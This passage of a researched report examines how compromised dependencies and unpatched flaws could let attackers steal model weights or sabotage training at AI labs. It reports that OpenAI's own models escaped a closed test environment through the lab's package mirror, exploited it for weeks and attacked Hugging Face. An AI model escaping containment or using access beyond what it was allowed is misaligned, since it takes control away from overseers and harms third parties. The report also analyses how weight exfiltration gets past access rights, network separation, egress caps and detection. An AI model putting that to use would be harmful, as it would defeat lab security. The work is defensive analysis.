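Two days after work resumed, the models were misusing the patched mirror again by a different method. Their attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI was still describing its work with the vendor on a patch. So "fully patched" can only have meant patched against the flaws that OpenAI and JFrog knew about at the time.

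JFrog's figure is still a useful measure of how fast a well-staffed lab can install a fix once it knows about a flaw and has the vendor's engineers helping. Other companies with their own Artifactory installations could not have known they needed a fix until JFrog announced its general one, three weeks after OpenAI's repair of 6 July. Such delays are normal, because announcing a flaw before a fix is ready would also alert attackers.

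JFrog updates the cloud version of Artifactory itself, so cloud customers didn't have to do anything. OpenAI ran its own copy. A lab has good reasons to do this, because a mirror inside its own network gives outsiders less to attack and doesn't depend on another company's servers. But the lab then has to notice each security advisory and install each update, and JFrog published advisories on four dates between 27 July and 28 August.

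### The attacks in September

The flaw in the 28 August advisory was more dangerous. With Artifactory's default settings, it let anyone who could reach the mirror over the network become its administrator without logging in. JFrog published fixed versions that day, and a settings change for customers who couldn't upgrade quickly. It is unclear who found the flaw, and nothing connects it with OpenAI's tests.

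Attackers were using the flaw by 1 September, four days later. The Stack reported that the security company watchTowr saw them gain administrator access to decoy servers it runs to observe attacks. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 2 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA added two more Artifactory flaws on 11 September. JFrog had published one of those on 27 July and the other on 12 August, so a company that had postponed the summer's updates now had three flaws that attackers were known to be using.

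A seven-day waiting period on updates to the mirror software would have delayed the fix until 4 September, three days after the attacks began. A lab that uses waiting periods for packages therefore needs a separate, faster rule for updating the mirror software that enforces them.

Neither The Stack nor the Canadian notice names a victim, so there is no public evidence that the September attacks reached an AI lab. OpenAI is known to use Artifactory, but it had just spent two months dealing with the program's flaws and was probably among the quickest to update. Careful organisations also keep their mirrors off the public internet, so an attacker would have to get inside the network first. A malicious package on an employee's computer could provide that access, and two computers on OpenAI's corporate network ran one in May.

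An intruder who gained administrator access to the mirror could try to replace the packages it serves. Hash checks against an existing lockfile would catch this, but they would not protect a team adding a package for the first time, because the team would normally get that first hash from the mirror too.

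## Could a compromised dependency lead to stolen weights or a sabotaged model?

The poisoned packages that reached AI companies in 2026 mostly searched for credentials, and no lab has reported losing weights to one. An attacker with a stolen credential still has to get past several barriers to copy a model. Malicious code running inside a job that reads the weights faces far fewer of those barriers. In either case, sabotage takes fewer steps than theft because the attacker doesn't have to get anything out of the lab.

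In 2024, the American research institute RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, shows that the list includes compromising outside code that a lab builds into its own. Anthropic divides an attack on its weights into getting in, gaining wider access, and taking the data out. A package that only collects passwords does the first step, so an attacker would still have to gain wider access and take out the weights.

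### From a stolen credential to copied weights

If a poisoned package copies an engineer's login session, the attacker can open whatever that engineer's account can. Most of a lab's staff don't need to read weights, so at a careful lab most stolen sessions wouldn't give access to them. This protection fails when accounts have more rights than their work requires. LiteLLM made that mistake by giving an internal tool the organisation owner's token. In 2024 OpenAI was using GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles to staff who asked for access, so that fewer of them would get broad ones. It also looked for unusual logins, which may expose a thief who uses a stolen session from an unfamiliar computer.

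An attacker who has taken over an engineer's account can request access to weights if the engineer can, but a second person has to approve the request, so one stolen account is not enough. This protection depends on the approver's attention, and someone who approves ten reasonable requests a day may not look closely at the eleventh. Approval also can't help when the engineer's request is genuine and malicious code on their computer misuses the access afterwards. Labs limit that danger by letting approvals expire.

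An attacker with permission to read the weights still needs a connection to the machines that store them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that RAND's framework requires labs to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, from the second of its five security levels upward. OpenAI connected its weight storage to its research environment by private links to reduce exposure to the internet. An attacker who controls a laptop would have to get from the office network into the research network, and a firewall between the two can block the connection. Shared services weaken this separation because machines on both sides need to reach them. OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment through one such service, the package mirror.

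An attacker who has gained access to the weights still has to copy them out of the lab's network. The lab can restrict outgoing data to a list of approved destinations, but this fails if the attacker controls one of the approved services. An egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave, works for any destination but only slows the transfer.

To detect intruders, a lab can log requests for weights, connections between networks and the volume of outgoing data, and have software flag unusual activity. Anthropic also uses decoys, which no employee has a reason to open, so any contact with one is suspicious. Detection fails when nobody reads the alerts, or when the intruder can delete the logs, as two researchers could at PyTorch in 2023.

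The five barriers aren't independent, so multiplying their odds understates an attacker's chances. If they were independent and each let through one attempt in five, only about one attempt in 3,000 would get past them all. But an administrator of the accounts system can often change access rights and approval rules together, and LiteLLM's October attacker did something similar with the owner's token. One well-chosen credential may therefore be more useful to an attacker than several ordinary ones.

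### When the code already runs beside the weights

Training jobs and inference servers need weights in readable form. As OpenAI has pointed out, weights are files that somebody must decrypt and deploy before anyone can use them. Encryption therefore protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but not if malicious code is running inside an inference server.

| Barrier | Attacker has a developer's credential | Malicious code runs in a job that reads the weights |
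|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Keep out most accounts | Already passed for this model; may still protect others |
| Second person's approval | Attacker must deceive a colleague or steal a second account | Probably doesn't apply, since jobs use machine accounts |
| Network separation | Keeps the attacker away from storage | Can't keep the code from the weights, but can keep it from the internet |
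| Egress limit | Slows the copying | Slows the copying just as much |
| Detection | Can notice odd logins and requests | Can't rely on odd reads, because the job reads weights anyway; can notice odd outgoing traffic |

The controls that still matter most are those on data leaving the network. Narrow access rights also help somewhat, because a job whose account can read only its own model exposes one set of weights, while a shared account for the whole cluster might expose every model the lab has trained.

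After its models escaped in July 2026, OpenAI introduced network controls designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. That is a sensible goal for defending against poisoned packages, since a poisoned package inside a training job is one compromised workload. But the same package can be in several places. If the training job and the gateway that controls its outbound traffic both contain it, the attacker starts with two compromises. A lab can reduce this risk by building the gateway from a small set of components that it doesn't use in the training cluster.

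A lab can also restrict outbound traffic more tightly on a training cluster than on an inference server. A training job rarely needs to contact outside systems, so the lab can block nearly all of that traffic. An inference server has to send answers to users, and an attacker could in principle send stolen data out with them. The defender's main advantage there is that model weights are much larger than answers.

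### What an egress limit buys

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights occupy 2 terabytes and the lab's network can send 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second. At that speed, an attacker could copy all the weights out in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the lab capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, the same copy would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

The cap gives a lab more time to respond. OpenAI's newer system for monitoring its own models gives a rough idea of how long a response might take, although it monitors models, not packages. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. Without the cap, the 2-terabyte copy would be complete in under 30 minutes. With it, 36 gigabytes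 would have left after the full hour, which is less than 2% of the file and too little to run the model.

All of this assumes that somebody notices. OpenAI's models had been exploiting the company's package mirror for 39 days before an outage led to an investigation. An intruder who sent out 10 megabytes a second for 39 days could take almost 34 terabytes, or nearly 17 copies of the hypothetical model. To make stealing one copy take longer than 39 days, the lab would need to cap outgoing data at about 0.6 megabytes a second. A thief could stay under the cap the whole time, so a lab should monitor the total data leaving over weeks as well as the speed at any moment.

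The cap is only useful if it applies to the total data leaving the protected network. If each of 1,000 machines may send 10 megabytes a second, together they can send 10 gigabytes a second and transfer the 2 terabytes in a little over three minutes. The cap should also reflect the smallest copy worth stealing. Operators often run models at reduced numerical precision, which shrinks the file. A copy at a quarter of the size would take about 14 hours to send under a total cap of 10 megabytes a second.

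A lab could quite possibly work within a limit of 10 megabytes a second for text. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of one), that allows about 2.5 million tokens a second, which is a lot for one group of servers. Images and video need far more. The harder problem is that labs also need to move weights, for example when they send a new model to another data centre. Each such transfer needs an exception to the limit, and an attacker who can use the exception can bypass the limit.

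Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls the company's egress controls preliminary. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until theft before detection becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. These controls are well suited to defending against poisoned packages because they don't depend on keeping malicious code out. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. The company has written that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

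### What fits under the limit

An egress limit protects large files. Most of what the attackers of 2022 to 2026 actually took, or said they had taken, was small.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (invented) | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Source code, in the amount offered for sale as Mistral's | 5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 8 minutes |
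| Keys and small files, at the most the torchtriton code could collect | 100 megabytes | Under a tenth of a second | 10 seconds |

A single password or signing certificate takes up only a few kilobytes, so no workable cap would noticeably delay its theft. Even if the cap prevents an attacker from copying a model's weights today, the attacker could still steal an administrator's key and use it to try again next month. After an intrusion, a lab therefore has to replace every credential that the malicious code could have read, even if the traffic logs show nothing unusual.

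The ideas behind a model may be worth nearly as much as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A competitor a year behind that stole that year's improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. Such an idea may be short enough to write in a few pages of code or explain in a half-hour phone call.

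They recommend dividing up knowledge so that fewer people and machines have access to all of it. For source code, this means a developer's login should open only the repositories that developer needs. This would have helped against the malware in the TanStack attack, which got into whatever repositories the affected employees could open. It also slows research, because people can't build on work they can't see, and the experts they consulted disagreed about when the strictest versions are worth it. Those experts thought attackers at every skill level could readily exploit people, for instance through bribery or careless conversation. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had listed expertise in supply chain attacks, so this is weak evidence on how dependencies compare with people as a way to attack a lab.

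### Four kinds of sabotage

Sabotage covers several different kinds of damage, and a check that catches one may miss another.

The crudest form of sabotage is to spoil a training run, so that the job crashes, loses its checkpoints or wastes days of computing. A poisoned package inside the job could do this with the job's own permissions, which have to include writing checkpoints. Attackers do sometimes include destructive code. The malware that reached Mistral's Python package, for example, had a function for deleting files. A lab can limit the loss by keeping backup copies that the job isn't allowed to overwrite or delete.

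Altered training code is less obvious because the run still finishes and produces a model, even though somebody has changed what the model learned. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a different routing rule or retry setting in the software that collects data can alter the composition of a training set without any change to the training code. Code review is unlikely to catch this if the change arrives in an updated dependency.

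An attacker can also change a model after training by altering or replacing the file that contains its weights. Public evidence about this comes mostly from model-sharing sites. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face carrying malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 21,000 places in their code. The flagged models were also the basis for 419 others. The paper extracted recurring patterns of use from about 1,150 files and found no sign in those patterns that developers had verified where a model came from.

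A scanner's flag doesn't prove that somebody tampered with a model. Some file formats can run code when a program opens them, so a scanner may flag a model whose maker had no bad intentions. Frontier labs are also less exposed than most developers because they train their main models themselves. They may still use outside models for secondary tasks such as filtering data or comparing results, and a model file that can run code is effectively another dependency.

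An attacker who tampers with the serving software can change what users receive without changing the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, changed the output of fifteen language and vision-language models by altering only the text and settings files around them, so a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. In this demonstration, the victim had already adopted the altered files, and the changes to the output were mild, such as an added line of text. It still shows that verifying a model requires verifying the software around it. Tampering with serving software is probably the easiest kind of sabotage to repair, since the lab can reinstall the software and keep the model. But it can affect every user at once, and the lab can't take back answers that people have already acted on.

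### The intern at ByteDance

One documented case of interference with AI training involved an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company later sued, alleging that the intern, a doctoral student, had tampered with code in June and July because of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). These are the company's allegations, and the reports on the lawsuit predate any hearing.

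The scale of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 chips, then among NVIDIA's best, and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called the posts exaggerated. Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024) gave a figure of $10 million in its headline. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

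At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 8,000 chips cost $384,000 a day. The sum in the lawsuit would pay for about three days of the whole cluster, and $10 million would pay for 26 days. If the intern had wasted the whole cluster's time throughout June and July, it would have cost about $23 million. Losses of tens of millions would therefore require nearly total disruption for most of two months, which is hard to believe if the company was monitoring its training runs at all.

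ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in its public statement and a reason to play it up in court, so the $1.1 million it sued for probably deserves more weight than the statement. That figure could still be too low, because there is little point in suing an intern for more money than they will ever have.

It is also unclear what the intern damaged. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project of its commercialisation technology team, not its commercial products or large language models. Insurance Journal (2024), citing the state-owned *Legal Weekly*, said the lawsuit concerned an attack on infrastructure for training large language models. Both descriptions could be right if the research project shared machines or tools with large language model training. Futurism noted that the company hadn't named the project.

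The ByteDance intern's case is relevant to what could happen after a poisoned package gets into a training job, because the package would start with much the same opportunity to interfere as a person allowed to change the job's code. If ByteDance's dates are right, the intern's interference went on for weeks. The case is no evidence that outsiders can get in through a package, since the intern already had an account and a place on a team.

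### Why sabotage may be harder to notice than theft

Stealing weights means moving a very large file across a boundary that the lab can watch, and the lab knows what 2 terabytes of outgoing traffic look like. Sabotage may only require changing a setting, without sending anything out. It can also be hard to detect, because the lab doesn't know exactly how good its next model ought to be. If a model turns out slightly worse than hoped, researchers could easily attribute that to poor data, a faulty chip or an idea that didn't work.

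Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems tend to get worse silently where ordinary software would crash. The usual monitoring tools measure speed and count errors, so they can't trace a change in a model's behaviour to its cause. The paper's example of unexplained change is a test of recognising prime numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Nothing suggests sabotage, but outside users had no way to work out why the model had changed. The lab's own staff would face a milder version of the same problem with a subtle attack.

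Sabotage may not always be harder to detect than theft. A lab would notice deleted checkpoints within hours. If a compromised public library degraded training for everyone who used it, other teams would probably notice and report the problem publicly. Theft can also go unnoticed, because the original weights stay in place and the lab may see no sign of the copying once the transfer ends. Subtle sabotage also requires detailed knowledge of how the lab trains its models, without which the change may have no effect or an obvious one. Sabotage is therefore harder to detect mainly when the attackers are well informed and want to stay hidden, and they are a much smaller group than the criminals behind most poisoned packages.

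Discovering tampering late is expensive because the lab may have to repeat much of the training run. Suppose tampering begins on day 20 of a 90-day run and the lab finds it on day 80. The lab can return to the checkpoint from day 20 and repeat 60 days of work. If it can't establish when the tampering began, it may have to restart the run.

### Signed builds, rebuilds and comparison runs

With signed builds, a cluster can reject any software that didn't come from the lab's own build pipeline. This stops an attacker from swapping the training program or the inference server after it's built. It doesn't help if the build included a poisoned package, because the pipeline signs that package along with everything else.

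Rebuilding from source would probably have exposed the TanStack releases, and it can also expose tampering inside the lab's own pipeline. But it won't reveal malicious code in the source itself, because the rebuilt copy will contain that code too.

Retraining a model or checking its hash reveals little about how the model was produced. Even untampered training runs with the same code and data don't produce identical weights, so a lab can't check a model by retraining it and comparing the files. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a hash can't establish whether a checkpoint came from the training procedure described in its attestation. A reviewer can read a training script and see what it does, but can't do the same with billions of weights. Hashes can detect changes made after training if a lab records the hash when training ends, stores it where the training job can't alter it, and checks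 it each time a server loads the model.

Comparison runs give weaker evidence, but they test the model itself. The lab trains a small model, or repeats a short stretch of a large run, with software it has good reason to trust, and compares the results with those from the updated software. Suppose five clean runs score between 71.0 and 71.8 on some test, and a sixth run with newly updated packages scores 68. The lab should find out why before it uses those packages in a large run. If the sixth run scores 71.1, the lab still can't rule out an attack, since one that lowered the score by half a point could be hidden in the normal variation.

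The two sides of the comparison must not share the suspect software, because two runs with the same poisoned package may well produce matching results. The same is true when checking a model in use, which a lab can do by sending identical questions to the live server and to a reference copy on a separate machine. This check could have caught the changes that Arif and colleagues made, as long as the reference copy didn't use the same altered files, but it could miss a change that appears only for rare inputs.

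Labs can't afford to repeat a full training run as a check, so damage that appears only at full scale could go undetected. But comparison runs also catch ordinary bugs and bad updates, which are far more common than sabotage, so a lab has good reason to pay for them even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely.

### Whether it has happened

No frontier lab has publicly confirmed that anyone stole its weights or sabotaged one of its models through a compromised dependency. News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to contain an independently confirmed case either. The closest incident is the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own models (Palmer, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, 2026). Flaws in outside software played a part, because the models got out through OpenAI's package mirror. But nobody had poisoned a package, and the attack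 came from inside a lab rather than targeting one.

An employee of a frontier lab has been convicted of stealing its secrets. A federal jury in San Francisco found a former Google software engineer guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The engineer had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China. Such documents would pass easily under any egress limit.

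The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Criminals usually try to sell what they steal or extort money for it, as the seller of Mistral's code did, and that makes the theft public. A state that had copied a model's weights would have strong reason to keep quiet. The lack of a confirmed case is hardly any evidence against subtle sabotage, since the lab itself might have mistaken the damage for a disappointing training run. Even an ordinary theft can take a long time to surface, as the four-month delay at CrowdSec showed. A case could also be documented in court files, or in local reporting that the international press hasn't picked up.

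## How fast must flaws be patched now, and what has haste broken?

An attacker who can't get a poisoned package into a lab can look for a known flaw that the lab hasn't fixed. For the most dangerous flaws, the lab may have a few days to install the fix, and occasionally only hours. In 2026, AI models found flaws much faster than the people who maintain the software could fix them. Governments responded by shortening their patching deadlines. In November, the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) on urgent patching.

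### From disclosure to first attack

Figures for how quickly attackers use a new flaw depend on which dates are compared. The count may start when somebody announces the flaw or when the maker releases a patch, and these can be weeks apart. It ends at the first attack anyone noticed, though there may have been earlier ones.

Mandiant studied 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers had used. On average, first use came five days after the patch was released, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The sample included flaws that attackers were using before a patch existed and left out the much larger number that nobody is known to have used, so the figure doesn't mean a typical flaw becomes dangerous in five days. It also predates the AI models that now find and exploit flaws.

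In 2026, the time between a flaw's disclosure or fix and reports of its exploitation varied widely. Attackers were using the worst Artifactory flaw four days after its disclosure, whereas CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not list the Ray flaw as exploited until 264 days after its fix. The quickest case involved PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The fixes came out at 13:30 UTC on 21 October, according to *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026). That same day, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported attempts to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

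On 27 October, CISA gave federal agencies two days to deal with the PHP flaws, but the extent of successful attacks, as opposed to attempts, was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A frontier lab has little reason to run PHP in a training cluster, though its public websites may well use it.

Most organisations repair flaws far more slowly than this. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That figure measures repair time, so it isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's five days. But an organisation that takes 43 days to fix a flaw like Artifactory's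 leaves attackers more than five weeks to use it.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

A security patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them to see where the flaw was. This narrows a search through perhaps a million lines of code to a few dozen. The attacker still has to work out why the old code was dangerous and how to reach it. Until a machine has the patch, it is in more danger than it was before the release.

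With open-source software, the comparison is even easier, because the corrected source code is public and often carries a note explaining the change. Projects try to reduce the danger by keeping the fix secret until everyone can install it. They give it in advance to distributors, which package the software for users, so that all can release it at the same time.

The PHP release shows how easily this arrangement fails. A researcher at the security company Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, had 71 days to prepare. Rumours spread on social media two days before the release. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated after the company deleted it. The foundation moved its announcement forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, a distributor, of publishing software containing the fix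 several hours early, which would have let attackers study the fix before most users could get it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

AI shortens the attacker's part of the work because a model can compare two versions of a program, judge which of many changes fixes a security flaw, and help write an exploit for it. Criminals were already using language models and AI agents to study patches in this way, according to a Google report published in November and cited in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026). CISA (2026) wrote more cautiously in June that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. Neither source gave a figure for the change.

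AI also increases the number of patches. Each patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Defenders have to apply nearly all of the patches, while an attacker can pick the most promising one to study. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

### Found, reported and repaired

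The best public figures on AI-discovered flaws come from Anthropic. In its Project Glasswing, about 50 partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

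The open-source repairs have been much slower. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a security mailing list message in which Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
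|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled even though the share repaired doubled. Between the two dates, the total number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while the number repaired grew by about three a day.

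By November, the models had generated 37,966 possible flaws, only a fraction of which had been reported. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step.

Some of the backlog is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The flaws counted as real include some that maintainers may reasonably decide not to fix, for example because no outsider can reach the faulty code. Anthropic also misses some repairs, because projects often fix a flaw without announcing it. But a flaw counts as repaired once the project releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

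In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the dashboard's figures against Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws, but the ledger listed 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but anyone can repeat the count. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check it.

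Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, so the daily rates above are approximate. Still, reports outnumber repairs by eight to one, and no plausible correction would close that gap. If Garrity is right that the dashboard overstates repairs, the gap is wider.

Part of the reason is that Mozilla has paid staff who know Firefox, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That average could include only flaws already repaired, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had not been, so the true average must be longer.

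PHP had paid developers and still took far longer. An outside audit had pointed to one of its two flaws in 2024, but the developers couldn't agree on a repair. Every option risked breaking existing programs, opening a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code, so the work repeatedly stalled. AI-assisted reviews in 2026 made the danger clear. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. This may be true, but human auditors had partly identified one of them two years earlier.

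OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the PHP flaws that Calif reported. When several teams find the same flaw within months, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too. It is therefore risky to assume that the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog are secret just because Anthropic hasn't published them.

Some of this software is probably in frontier labs' clusters. Anthropic wrote that the projects it scanned support "much of our own infrastructure", and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. The published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel and in runc, a program that starts containers on many clusters. A lab can install the fixes for those flaws. For flaws that have no fix yet, it has to limit who can reach the software or, if it knows about the flaw, write its own fix.

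### Three days for the worst flaws

In June 2026 CISA replaced its patching rule for US federal agencies. The old rule gave agencies 14 days to fix any recent flaw in the catalogue of exploited ones. Under the new rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control of the system.

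Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by a security company, sets out the resulting deadlines:

| Deadline | Examples of flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for earlier break-ins | Attackers are known to have used the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | No known attacks yet, but the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and it gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers are known to have used |
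| 60 days | Lower-risk flaws, such as one on an internal machine that gives only partial control |
| Next system upgrade | The answer to all four questions is no |

The check for earlier break-ins matters because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Under the rule, an agency may also get more time to fix a machine if it takes the machine off the public internet.

When CISA tested the rule on one large agency's flaws, only 1% had to be fixed within three days, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's catalogue, expected three-day deadlines to be common in practice and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

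A deadline triggered by known attacks can also start too late. CISA added the Artifactory flaw to its catalogue a day after attackers began using it, and until then an agency with an internal mirror would not have faced the strictest deadline.

Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, applies matching rules to providers from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Unless they have evidence otherwise, providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack. They may make a flaw unreachable instead of repairing it immediately, which helps when the repair is risky. The deadlines are only advice for everyone else.

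Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has put more emphasis on ordinary precautions. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

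This is good evidence about common criminals, who go after whatever is easiest to break into, but weaker evidence about attackers of a frontier lab, whose weights may be worth a determined attacker's time and money. The NCSC also can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and skilful attacks probably go unnoticed more often.

A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was more urgent, describing frontier models as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. Two AI models had just broken through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. The two NCSC statements are compatible, since the first described real attacks and the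 second a test of what the newest models can do. But faster patching would help less than reducing exposure against a model that can break into a network without using a published flaw.

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, told organisations to consider disconnecting exposed PHP applications until they could install the fix. The NSA urged owners to take unpatched systems offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on the day of the release. Faster patching would not have helped many older systems, because the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

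### The outages of November 2026

Less than four weeks after the PHP fixes, a classified NSA network went down. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems, including some at the NSA, to "not come back up".

It was one of several disruptions within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations:

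| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, later traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
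| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | NSA | Routine maintenance; urgent patching, according to Clayton |

Only the NSA's outage has a stated link to urgent patching. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or caused by attackers. Microsoft had started installing its defective fix in the summer, which suggests that haste did not cause its outage. A slow rollout helps people catch a defect only if its effects appear during the rollout.

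Clayton's explanation is plausible, and he oversees the US intelligence agencies, but he gave it in a television interview without technical details. The remark doesn't show whether the patch was faulty or old machines failed to restart, which can happen after any maintenance. The Associated Press also reported that PHP repairs had caused some limited outages and delays elsewhere.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

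The standard example of a harmful update dates from 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many companies' computers, sent its customers a faulty configuration file. Windows machines that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

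CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction. Staff often had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

The file told the software how to recognise new kinds of attack; it didn't patch a flaw. CrowdStrike distributed such files quickly and to everyone at once because a late warning is of little use. An automated check had wrongly approved this one. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software so that others would meet any problems first, but that setting didn't cover these files. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing them in stages and gave customers control over when to install them.

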